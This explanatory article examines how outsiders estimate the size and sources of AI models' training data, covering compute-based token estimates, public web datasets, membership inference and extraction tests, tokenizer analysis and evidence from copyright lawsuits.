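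When a developer doesn't disclose its hardware, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across tests. In trials on models with known compute, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method is likely to overestimate compute for models trained on unusually good data, because they can score well with little compute.

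Combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with the formula gives the following token counts, at 20 tokens per parameter and at five times that ratio.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 100 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | low precision | 8 trillion | 19 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | low precision | 11 trillion | 25 trillion |
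| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | low precision | 13 trillion | 29 trillion |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | low precision | 15 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 22 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | high precision | 39 trillion | 88 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | not in the list | 41 trillion | 91 trillion |

The labels describe confidence in the compute figures, so Grok 3's token count is still very uncertain even though its compute estimate is labeled "high precision". In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 6 to 13 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter.

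A newer model doesn't necessarily have a larger training set. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

### Leaks, remarks and published token counts

Much of the evidence on closed models comes from leaks and passing remarks. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute relies on secondhand reports that allow only a rough guess at the hardware and training time. Epoch's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, which could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, although its list of large models labels the same estimate "low precision". A 31-fold error in compute becomes a 5.6-fold error in tokens, which would put GPT-4's training set between 1.5 and 47 trillion tokens. The 2023 estimates of 2 trillion and 28 trillion both fall within that range.

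On-the-record remarks are more reliable than anonymous leaks, because a named person has to answer for them, but they tend to be imprecise. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimates that training used 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies 6 to 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter.

A leaked token count would be more direct, but no square root would shrink its errors, and it might include repeated passes over the same data. Several news reports of the same leak may share one source, so repetition is weak confirmation.

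Token counts from open developers help show what is plausible. *ÜberWeb* lists 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Grok 4 used nearly 300 times as much compute, yet the standard formula estimates only 41 trillion tokens for it. xAI could have trained a very large model on a similar amount of text, but the comparison suggests that 41 trillion is not an upper limit.

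### How large an error to state

The formula estimates tokens processed, not dataset size, and Villalobos and colleagues give one to four passes as typical.

For Grok 4, it is reasonable to assume that the compute estimate is right to within a factor of three, that pre-training used between half and all of that compute, and that xAI trained on 20 to 400 tokens per active parameter. The upper limit of 400 is DeepSeek-V3's ratio. A higher ratio, like Trinity Large's, is less likely because, as Villalobos and colleagues note, developers tend to overtrain their largest models less than their smaller ones.

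The geometric midpoints of these ranges give an estimate of about 73 trillion tokens processed. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the estimate could be off by a factor of about 2.6 either way, which gives a range of 28 to 190 trillion. If the model made one to four passes over the data, the dataset would contain about 36 trillion distinct tokens, with a range of roughly 11 to 120 trillion.

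Estimates of a closed model's dataset size should allow for an error of at least a factor of three in either direction, and more if the compute figure comes from a leak. The middle estimate for Grok 4 is close to the standard formula's 41 trillion tokens partly by luck, because overtraining raises the number of tokens processed while repeated passes lower the number of distinct ones. The range also includes synthetic text, so the amount of human-written text could be much smaller.

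## Comparing undisclosed training sets with public datasets

Outsiders can estimate the size of Grok 4's training set but can't measure it directly. Public datasets are easier to study because anyone with enough storage can download them. They show how much text a developer could get from the open web and how much of it remains after cleaning.

Nearly all the large public datasets come from Common Crawl's dated snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face built FineWeb from 96 snapshots and gives the sizes of most of the older datasets in the table below. The figures for DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC come from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025).

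| Dataset | Date | Made from | Tokens | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | one snapshot | 172 billion | English only, strict rules of thumb |
| The Pile | 2021 | one snapshot and other collections, including Books3 | 340 billion | favours pages like those that Reddit users link to |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | Common Crawl | 500 billion | rules of thumb, no copies or near-copies |
| SlimPajama | 2023 | RedPajama, the rebuild of LLaMA's dataset | 627 billion | no short documents or near-copies |
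| RedPajama v2 | 2023 | 84 snapshots | 20 trillion | light, with quality labels for users to filter by |
| Dolma | 2024 | 25 snapshots and other sources | 3 trillion | quality and toxicity filters |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | 2024 | crawls from 2013 to 2022 | 24 trillion | light, with many near-copies left in |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 96 snapshots | 15 trillion | rules of thumb, no near-copies within a snapshot |
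| FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | FineWeb | 1.3 trillion | educational pages only |
| Nemotron-CC | by 2025 | Common Crawl | 6.3 trillion, of which 1.9 trillion synthetic | no near-copies anywhere in the set |

Public datasets have grown mainly because their makers use more Common Crawl snapshots and filter more lightly. Their size also depends on how much text the makers set out to collect. *Dolma* aimed for 2 to 3 trillion tokens, assumed that cleaning would shrink the text at least tenfold, and used only as much of Common Crawl as it needed. So the size of a public dataset doesn't measure how much text the web holds.

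Documentation also varies. Hugging Face released FineWeb together with the processing code and every model it trained to test its choices. RedPajama v2 leaves most of the filtering to the user, so two developers who say they used it may have trained on quite different text.

Newer collections cover material that these datasets lack. FineWeb-2 extends FineWeb to other languages, and finepdfs contains text from PDF files. The Common Pile and Common Corpus include only text that is openly licensed or in the public domain.

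### How much text survives each step

Penedo and colleagues report how many tokens were left after each stage of making FineWeb.

| Stage | Tokens left | Share of the first count |
|---|---|---|
| Basic filters | 36 trillion | 100% |
| Removing near-copies within each snapshot | 20 trillion | 56% |
| Rules on punctuation, short lines and repetition | 15 trillion | 42% |
| Keeping only educational pages (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion | 4% |

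The basic filters drop adult sites, pages in languages other than English, and pages that are repetitive or badly formed. There is no token count from before this stage, but results from other projects suggest that it removes the most data. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that this stage cut 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents to 38.7 billion, about 15% of them. The Dolma team's first round of filtering cut 175.1 terabytes to 27.7, about 16% of the original size.

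The order of the filters affects how much each one seems to remove. The Olmo 3 team ran its English filter last because it is the slowest, and that filter removed only 2.5% of the documents. Far more than 2.5% of Common Crawl is in other languages, so the earlier filters had probably removed most of the non-English text.

Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies of pages across all 96 snapshots. The software makes a set of short fingerprints from each page's five-word sequences, groups pages that are at least about 75% alike, and keeps one page from each group at random. This left only 4 trillion tokens. The researchers expected a much better dataset, but a model trained on it did little better than one trained on the text with the near-copies left in.

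To find out why, they looked at one snapshot from 2013. Removing near-copies of pages in other snapshots had cut about 460 billion of its tokens and left 31 billion. A model trained on the removed text, after a separate clean-up, performed better than a model trained on what was left, which had more adverts and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online for years and appear in many snapshots, while a page that appears only once is more likely to be junk. They then chose to remove near-copies only within each snapshot.

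FineWeb can therefore contain the same page up to 96 times, and one training pass over it may include some pages dozens of times. Without those repeats, FineWeb would have at most 4 trillion tokens. Nemotron-CC, where near-copies were removed from the whole set, has a similar 4.4 trillion tokens excluding synthetic text. The two datasets were cleaned differently, so the match may be partly luck.

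In the European summaries, a developer that trained only on FineWeb would tick the top box, for more than 10 trillion tokens. If it had removed near-copies across snapshots, it would tick the middle box, so the top box doesn't guarantee 10 trillion tokens of different text.

### Models with fully open data

Many companies let people download a model's parameters but not its training data. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, distinguishes four things a developer can disclose about data. A list of sources mostly helps people whose work the developer may have used. The exact mixture is useful for theory, the filtering method lets others repeat the work, and the full dataset lets them build on it. The index counts data as open if the developer discloses any one of the four, so a model listed as having "open data" may still lack the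 part a reader needs.

Apertus, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 are among the best-documented models. Apertus and SmolLM3 were each trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, and most of Olmo 3's pre-training text comes from Common Crawl. The AI Accountability Lab grades a few less famous models as high as Apertus or higher, including Luciole, from OpenLLM France, and two small models from the French company Pleias.

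These models trail the leading closed ones on general benchmarks, but the gap is weak evidence about the data because the developers also had very different amounts of compute. If SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-70B each processed 10 trillion tokens, their training took about 1.8 × 10²³ and 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively. Grok 4's training is estimated to have taken nearly 2,800 times as much compute as SmolLM3-3B's and about 120 times as much as Apertus-70B's.

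Post-training differs as well. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work, and used specialised models to write examples for reasoning and coding. Either kind of example could raise a benchmark score without any additional web text.

An open model's score gives a lower limit on what models trained on public text can achieve. If Apertus can do something, a developer doesn't need private data to do it. But if Apertus fails at a task, private data may still be unnecessary, because a larger model trained on public text might succeed.

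Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of data. Penedo and colleagues trained small models, identical except for their data, on 350 billion tokens from each of several datasets. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, another public dataset, needed about 300 billion to reach that score.

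A good filter can therefore raise scores as much as training on several times more text, at least on these tests. But the models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the filter favours text that resembles school material, which MMLU and ARC largely test. As the title of *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* suggests, part of the gain comes from matching the data to the test. A dataset built for exam questions might be a poor choice for a model that has to negotiate a contract or write dialogue.

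### Do all developers train on the same web?

If Open Future is right that the major developers all pre-train on more or less the same public text, the lists of top websites in their European summaries should be nearly identical. Open Future also suggests that if everyone uses the same public text, regulators should worry less about fitting data collection into copyright law and more about sharing the profits with the people and institutions that produce the text.

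The summaries are consistent with this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia (in its August 2026 summary for Nemotron 3 and 3.5) and Mistral (in its summary for Ministral 3 8B) all name Common Crawl, though Google names no dataset. The descriptions of crawled websites also overlap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral mention sites for sharing or hosting documents, and OpenAI and Mistral mention patents. However, these categories are so broad that they would fit almost any large web crawl.

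Another hint is that the crawling periods OpenAI and Nvidia give both begin in 2013. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a pool built from all of Common Crawl's raw files from 2013 to 2022, which takes up 340 terabytes compressed. Both companies may have included Common Crawl's pages in what they call crawled data, but neither explains the date.

A proper test would compare the lists of websites in the training sets and the public datasets, but nobody can do this yet. Nvidia's summary, updated on 10 August, lists only two websites, github.com and youtube.com. That is more than OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral discloses, but far too few for a useful comparison.

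Identical lists of sources wouldn't show that two training sets are alike, because developers choose how to filter and mix the data. C4, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu all come from Common Crawl, yet FineWeb is almost 90 times the size of C4, and models trained on FineWeb-Edu get quite different test results from models trained on FineWeb.

Not every developer uses all the available text. According to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an online comparison of the summaries, the training data for Microsoft's Phi-4 models is in the middle size range, below 10 trillion tokens. Some open datasets contain more text than that from Common Crawl alone.

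It is harder to say whether Common Crawl could supply the largest closed models. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens fall within the range estimated for Grok 4 but are less than half of the middle estimate of 36 trillion. The rest could come from other languages, lighter filtering, synthetic text or private sources, or the estimate could be too high.

Closed developers certainly add material that isn't in Common Crawl. They run their own crawlers, though these can't reach everything either. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that a quarter of the thousand most-visited websites restrict AI crawlers. OpenAI also has its partners' archives, Anthropic has physical texts, and Google DeepMind lists commercially licensed data for Gemini 3 Pro. All three companies and Mistral train on data from their users, while Nvidia reports using none.

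OpenAI also trained Astra partly on transcripts of audio and video, which add spoken words that a web crawl would miss. Anthropic reports no audio or video for Claude Opus 5, but it lists speech-to-text models among its sources of synthetic data, so it may have used transcripts too.

These additions don't refute Open Future, whose claim is only about core pre-training. The summaries cover all stages of training together, and much of the user data and specially written material could belong to post-training. Developers most likely share a large base of public web text and differ in how they filter it and what they add. We can't tell from the summaries how large this shared base is.

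### Licences and errors in public datasets

Anyone can download a public dataset, but it may still be unclear who wrote its contents and on what terms. Hugging Face released FineWeb under an open licence, as the DataComp-LM team did with its data. Such a licence lets people use the collection, but its compilers can't grant rights to the billions of pages that others wrote. Blankvoort warns that many AI models are trained on openly licensed datasets that still contain copyrighted material.

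The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace public datasets back to their origins, has found that the sites hosting them often give the wrong licence or none at all. It has also found that a few sources and languages dominate these datasets. The web datasets in this section have the same bias towards English, since the web data for C4, FineWeb and Olmo 3 was filtered to remove pages in other languages.

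Sources disagree about whether Common Crawl respects websites' restrictions. The *DataComp-LM* paper states that Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may not collect from a website, and honours requests to delete pages. The AI Accountability Lab cites a 2025 report in The Atlantic that Common Crawl ignores paywalls and blocks. If the report is right, the problem affects nearly every dataset in the table.

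DataComp-LM matched each of its files to one of Common Crawl's so that any deletion there could be repeated, but this doesn't change copies that developers have already downloaded. The lab found that developers rarely explain what they do when a public dataset is taken down after a copyright complaint, as Books3 was.

Filtering mistakes spread the same way, because dataset makers borrow each other's rules. C4 excludes every page that contained a curly bracket, a character common in computer code. Hugging Face kept that rule for FineWeb five years later, though in a test the rule removed 2.8% of tokens and improved results only slightly. A programming tutorial with one line of JavaScript could therefore be missing from both datasets.

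The Olmo 3 team removed pages whose web addresses contain banned words or parts of words, using the lists from FineWeb and RefinedWeb. If such a list included "sex", the University of Essex's website could be missing from all three datasets. The filter removed only about 1% of documents, but test scores wouldn't show that a university's website was missing.

Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb according to an AI model's ratings. It had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with an emphasis on school-level knowledge. It then trained a smaller model to predict those ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. The smaller model did well on pages it hadn't seen before, but it was tested against Llama's own ratings, so the test couldn't catch Llama's mistakes. FineWeb-Edu has more about education and history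 than FineWeb does, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel. Meta hasn't published Llama 3's pre-training data, so nobody outside the company can check how that data shaped the ratings.

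## Testing whether particular material was in a training set

Public datasets show which texts a developer could have used, but outsiders who want to know whether it used a particular page or book have to test the finished model or wait for a lawsuit to reveal the records. Researchers use some of the same tests to look for exam questions in training sets. The most demanding tests require the probability that the model gives to every token, while others require only the model's answers or its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

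### Membership inference

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set. The simplest version is the loss test. Training makes the tokens of each text slightly more likely, so a model should predict a text from its training set a little better than similar text from elsewhere. The tester runs the text through the model, notes the probability *p* of each token given the tokens before it, and averages the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

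loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens)

If a model's loss on a text is below some threshold, the tester concludes that the text was in the training set. This can be wrong because some text is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it. A page of stock phrases outside the training set can have a lower loss than an unusual page that the developer did use.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) proposed a refinement called Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least likely tokens. New text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities, such as an odd surname, and training on the text would have raised those probabilities. For a 100-token passage with K set to 20, the tester takes the 20 tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. A high average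 suggests that the passage was in the training set.

The test of Min-K% Prob used 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which the models had probably trained on, and 394 pages created from 2023 onwards, which they could not have trained on. The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a random text from the training set scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five open models, compared with 0.67 for the loss test.

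On a later version of GPT-3, Min-K% Prob scored 0.88 at distinguishing 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised from 50 books first published in 2023. Shi and colleagues then ran it on 100 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta used for LLaMA. It flagged more than half of the excerpts in nearly 90% of those books. The researchers called this strong evidence that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Books3.

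### Old texts and new texts

In both experiments, the texts from the training set were old and the others were new, so a test could succeed by telling old writing from new. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows how easy that is, using "blind" tests that never consult a model. On the Wikipedia pages, the best published method caught 43.2% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. At the same error rate, a rule based only on the dates mentioned on each page caught 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%. On the book excerpts, the word-count classifier scored 0.91, compared with 0.88 for Min-K% Prob, which had access to GPT-3.

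The blind tests did better on all eight collections that Das and colleagues examined. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, also used word counts and found the same fault in six collections. Even a one-month difference in date can matter. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to one conference. These results don't prove that Min-K% Prob was detecting dates, but they mean that its high scores can't show that it was detecting training.

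A fair comparison needs a model whose developer randomly held out part of the data before training. The Pile has such a held-out part, and the Pythia models were trained on the rest. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports five tests on these models. The table compares the tests' scores for the 12-billion-parameter model with the earlier averages on Wikipedia pages. The columns cover different models, so only the broad pattern matters.

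| Test | Old pages against new pages | Texts from the same sources |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.67 | 0.513 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.72 | 0.521 |
| Loss compared with a second model's loss | 0.66 | 0.558 |

When both groups come from the same sources, the tests do little better than chance. Code from GitHub was the only kind of text on which any test scored above 0.6.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a document was in a training set. First, developers train on huge amounts of text in about one pass, so each document leaves little trace in the model. Second, documents overlap with one another. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia pages also appeared somewhere in the training data, so it isn't clear that those pages were entirely new to the model.

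Better methods improve detection only slightly. The strongest tests train many copies of a model, some with a given text and some without, and measure how much the text's presence changes the loss. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 such copies, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Under normal conditions, with 20 tokens per parameter and a single pass, no score reached 0.7, and one model scored only 0.547. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Repeated text is therefore easier to detect, so a page that appears dozens of times in FineWeb is a better target than one that appears once.

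Nobody outside a frontier company can afford to train 128 copies of its model, the number that Hayes and colleagues used for each test. Cheaper methods are hard to apply to closed models. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to flag new text made of common words, and that an improved version needs the probabilities of every possible next token, which closed models don't provide. When OpenAI's interface offered probabilities, it gave them only for the 20 most likely tokens, leaving out the unlikely ones that Min-K% Prob depends on. Progress on open models has been slow. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, from September 2026, reports average scores of only 56 to 62 out of 100 for Min-K% Prob across five models.

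### Testing whole books

A book has hundreds of paragraphs, and the weak signals from them can add up to a stronger one. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the reason for a general shift from testing single documents to testing whole datasets.

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) applied the idea to OpenAI's models. The researchers' group, the AI Disclosures Project, had legal copies of 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media and split them into 13,962 paragraphs. O'Reilly Media lets anyone read chapters one and four and the first 1,500 characters of every other chapter. The rest is behind a paywall, and OpenAI had no licence for it.

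Each model took a multiple-choice quiz. For every paragraph, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three paraphrases, and the model being tested had to pick the original from the four versions. It answered each question in all 24 possible orders, so that a preference for answer A couldn't affect the result. Each book's score was the average success rate over its paragraphs.

A high score alone is weak evidence that a book was in the training set, because capable models are good at telling human prose from a paraphrase. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even for books published after its training data ended in October 2023. It is more useful to compare scores for older and newer books. On paywalled text, the AUC was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.54 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o's AUC was only 0.64 when Rosenblat and colleagues scored single paragraphs instead of whole books.

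The 0.82 figure comes from comparing 19 older books with 5 newer ones. The older book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs. With so few books, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Parts of two of the newer books were also online as early drafts before October 2023. If OpenAI trained on those drafts, the true separation would be larger than 0.82.

This comparison also splits the books by date, the flaw that Das and colleagues identified. Rosenblat and colleagues have a reasonable defence, because the quiz compares each paragraph only with paraphrases of itself, which mention the same names and events. They also tried false cutoff dates before October 2023, which gave paragraph scores of 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.635 for the real date. GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff and showed almost no effect. They take this as evidence that the dates do not explain the result,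 but a smaller model may memorise less.

The study gives weaker evidence that OpenAI had access to the paywalled text. GPT-4o's score was higher for paywalled text than for free text (0.82 against 0.64), but differences in style and position could explain that gap. When the researchers compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled one, the free text scored slightly higher (0.80 against 0.74). All the tested books were in LibGen, a pirate library, though some text could also have come from quotations or from users who pasted it into ChatGPT. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, runs O'Reilly Media and so has an interest in the result. The evidence makes it fairly likely that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on some O'Reilly text, but it doesn't show where the text came from.

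### Reproducing text

If a model can write out a long passage word for word, the evidence that it was trained on that passage is much stronger. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3. It measured the probability that a model, given 50 tokens from a book, would continue with exactly the next 50, and counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%.

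A model reaches the threshold only if it gives each of the 50 tokens an average probability of about 87%. If each token had a 50% chance, the exact passage would appear about once in a quadrillion attempts.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, having memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of a book nearly word for word.

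If a model reproduces a long passage exactly, its parameters must encode the text, so the text must have been in the training data in some form. This doesn't prove which copy the developer used. The text of a famous novel could have come from quotations on the web, a purchased or scanned copy, or a pirate library. A model's failure to reproduce a book is even weaker evidence about its training data. Several of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested are known to have been trained on Books3, but most of the books in it left too little trace for the tests to detect.

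Reproduction and membership inference also detect different things. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily they could show that it was in the training set.

### Traces in the tokenizer

A tokenizer can reveal something about training data without access to the model. Companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate their costs. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) presents a way to use a tokenizer to estimate the mix of languages and code in the data it was trained on.

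Developers build most tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The software starts with single bytes, which are roughly single characters, and finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text. It merges that pair into one token, counts again, and merges the next most common pair, often tens of thousands of times. The tokenizer lists the merges in order, so the list ranks what was common in the sample. For GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is common in code and rare in prose.

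Hayase and colleagues turn each merge into an inequality. Suppose that pair A occurs 10 times per thousand characters in English and once in Python code, while pair B occurs twice in English and 8 times in Python. If the tokenizer merged B before A, B must have been more common in the sample. With a share *a* of English, this means:

2*a* + 8(1 − *a*) > 10*a* + 1(1 − *a*)

This simplifies to *a* < 7/15, so English made up less than 47% of the sample. Every other merge gives similar limits. The researchers' counts come from their own samples of each language, so the limits can conflict slightly, and a computer finds the mix that violates them least.

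The method's typical error was about 0.015 percentage points on tokenizers trained on ten languages for the test. The error rose to about 1.7 points when the counts for a tokenizer built on general web pages were estimated from Wikipedia. The method estimated that code made up 63% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, which OpenAI also used for GPT-4, and 58% for the early Claude models' tokenizer. It estimated that non-English text made up 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer, up from 3% for GPT-3.5's. These estimates are consistent with the possibility that large closed models use a lot of text that English datasets such as FineWeb leave out.

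The main risk in inferring a model's training data from its tokenizer is that the developer may have built the two on different data. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training mix, but the method estimated 23.1% for the tokenizer's data. It also estimated that only 11.3% of the tokenizer's data was web text, while Common Crawl and C4 together made up 82% of the model's training mix. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer mostly from books because books use more standard vocabulary. Developers also reuse other companies' tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with all 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so only the later merges carry information about Meta's data. A company can also keep its tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

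### What lawsuits have revealed

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Three American cases have produced the most information about sources of training data, though the main issue in each is fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, a lawsuit brought by a group of authors, the court found that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and kept them in a central library. Anthropic also bought and scanned printed books. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library*, a legal analysis, reports that Anthropic's training data came from both pirated and purchased books. The purchased books may be similar to the "acquired physical texts" that Anthropic mentions in its European filing.

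The court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that downloading and keeping the pirated ones was not. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 to a $1.5 billion settlement covering about 482,000 works. The settlement's list shows which books Anthropic downloaded, but not whether it used them to train a particular model.

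In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge ruled in June 2025 that training Llama on thirteen authors' books was fair use. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), from a site that tracks such cases, notes that the ruling rested on a record with no evidence of harm to the market for the books. The authors' remaining claim is that Meta uploaded books to other people while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users exchange pieces of files.

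More information has come out through that claim. TorrentFreak's *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues* quotes a 2026 court response in which Meta's lawyer says the company used BitTorrent because the datasets in Anna's Archive, another pirate library, were available in bulk only that way. On 19 October, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen and Anna's Archive, or to use BitTorrent to do so. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it later deleted.

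The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of news articles. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* describes internal messages that the court unsealed. In one of them, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that its models are "particularly good at predicting text of news articles". His remark amounts to a loss test by someone with full access, though it doesn't identify any article.

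The publishers claim that the case covers 10.8 million works. As of 2 November 2026, the court had not ruled on either side's request to decide the fair use question without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The publishers' latest brief is public only in redacted form, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), and the full version is under seal.

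### Sworn evidence and statistical evidence

In an Indian court case, the news agency ANI tried to prove that OpenAI had trained on its articles by showing similar text from ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* explains that most of the articles dated from August and September 2024, after the models' training data ended. ChatGPT had probably found them by searching the web. The samples therefore failed to prove that OpenAI had trained on ANI's content, though OpenAI agreed that it had.

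Sworn answers and internal documents can identify a source, the date of a download and the people who approved it, which no test of a model's output can do. People also face penalties for lying under oath, while a statistical test may be wrong without anyone noticing. But companies still choose how to describe their conduct. Meta's admission that it took data from Anna's Archive is more credible than its claim that it needed BitTorrent, because the admission helps the other side and the claim is part of Meta's defence.

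Courts also investigate only what a case requires. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that a magistrate judge refused a request from rights holders in three related suits against Meta for details of how OpenAI and Anthropic had used BitTorrent. Settlements can end disclosure altogether. The cases take years, so they mostly concern older models, while anyone can quiz a new model within days of its release.

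### Which method suits which question

No public test can reliably show whether a single document was in a training set. Suppose a website owner tests 1,000 pages, of which 100 were in the training set. At the best published rates for the Wikipedia pages, the test would correctly flag 43 pages and wrongly flag 45. Even those rates are probably too favorable because of the difference in dates. Tests are more likely to work on a document that many sites have copied.

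For a single book, long verbatim reproduction is the best evidence that the text was in the training data. If the model doesn't reproduce the text, a multiple-choice quiz can still give weaker evidence, especially when the tester has many comparable books published before and after the training cutoff. Only the company's records can show whether it bought the book or pirated it.

To test for a whole dataset, testers can combine results from thousands of documents, but they need a fair comparison group. A publisher could create one by choosing a random tenth of its new articles and keeping them offline until after a model's cutoff. Any consistent difference between the two groups would point to training rather than to dates or style. This method can't help with models that already exist. For those, court records are the best source if someone has sued over the right dataset.

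Of these methods, only analyzing the tokenizer gives percentages for the overall mix, and it works best for languages and code. It can't distinguish a training set of 10 trillion tokens from one of 100 trillion with the same proportions. Lawsuits don't reveal the total size either, because they have mostly concerned books and news. Even five million books of 100,000 tokens each would total only 500 billion tokens, 5% of the threshold for the largest size category in the European filings.

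## Estimating how much human-written text exists

Books alone would supply relatively little text, so estimating the total requires measuring the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the raw stock of public human-written text, before removing low-quality material or adjusting for training on the same text more than once. Their three estimates cover different parts of the web, and the largest is over 20 times the smallest.

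| Part of the web | Middle estimate (tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web (pages that search engines can find) | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including pages behind logins | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

### Pages, bytes and tokens

For the indexed web, the researchers multiply three numbers:

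raw stock = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

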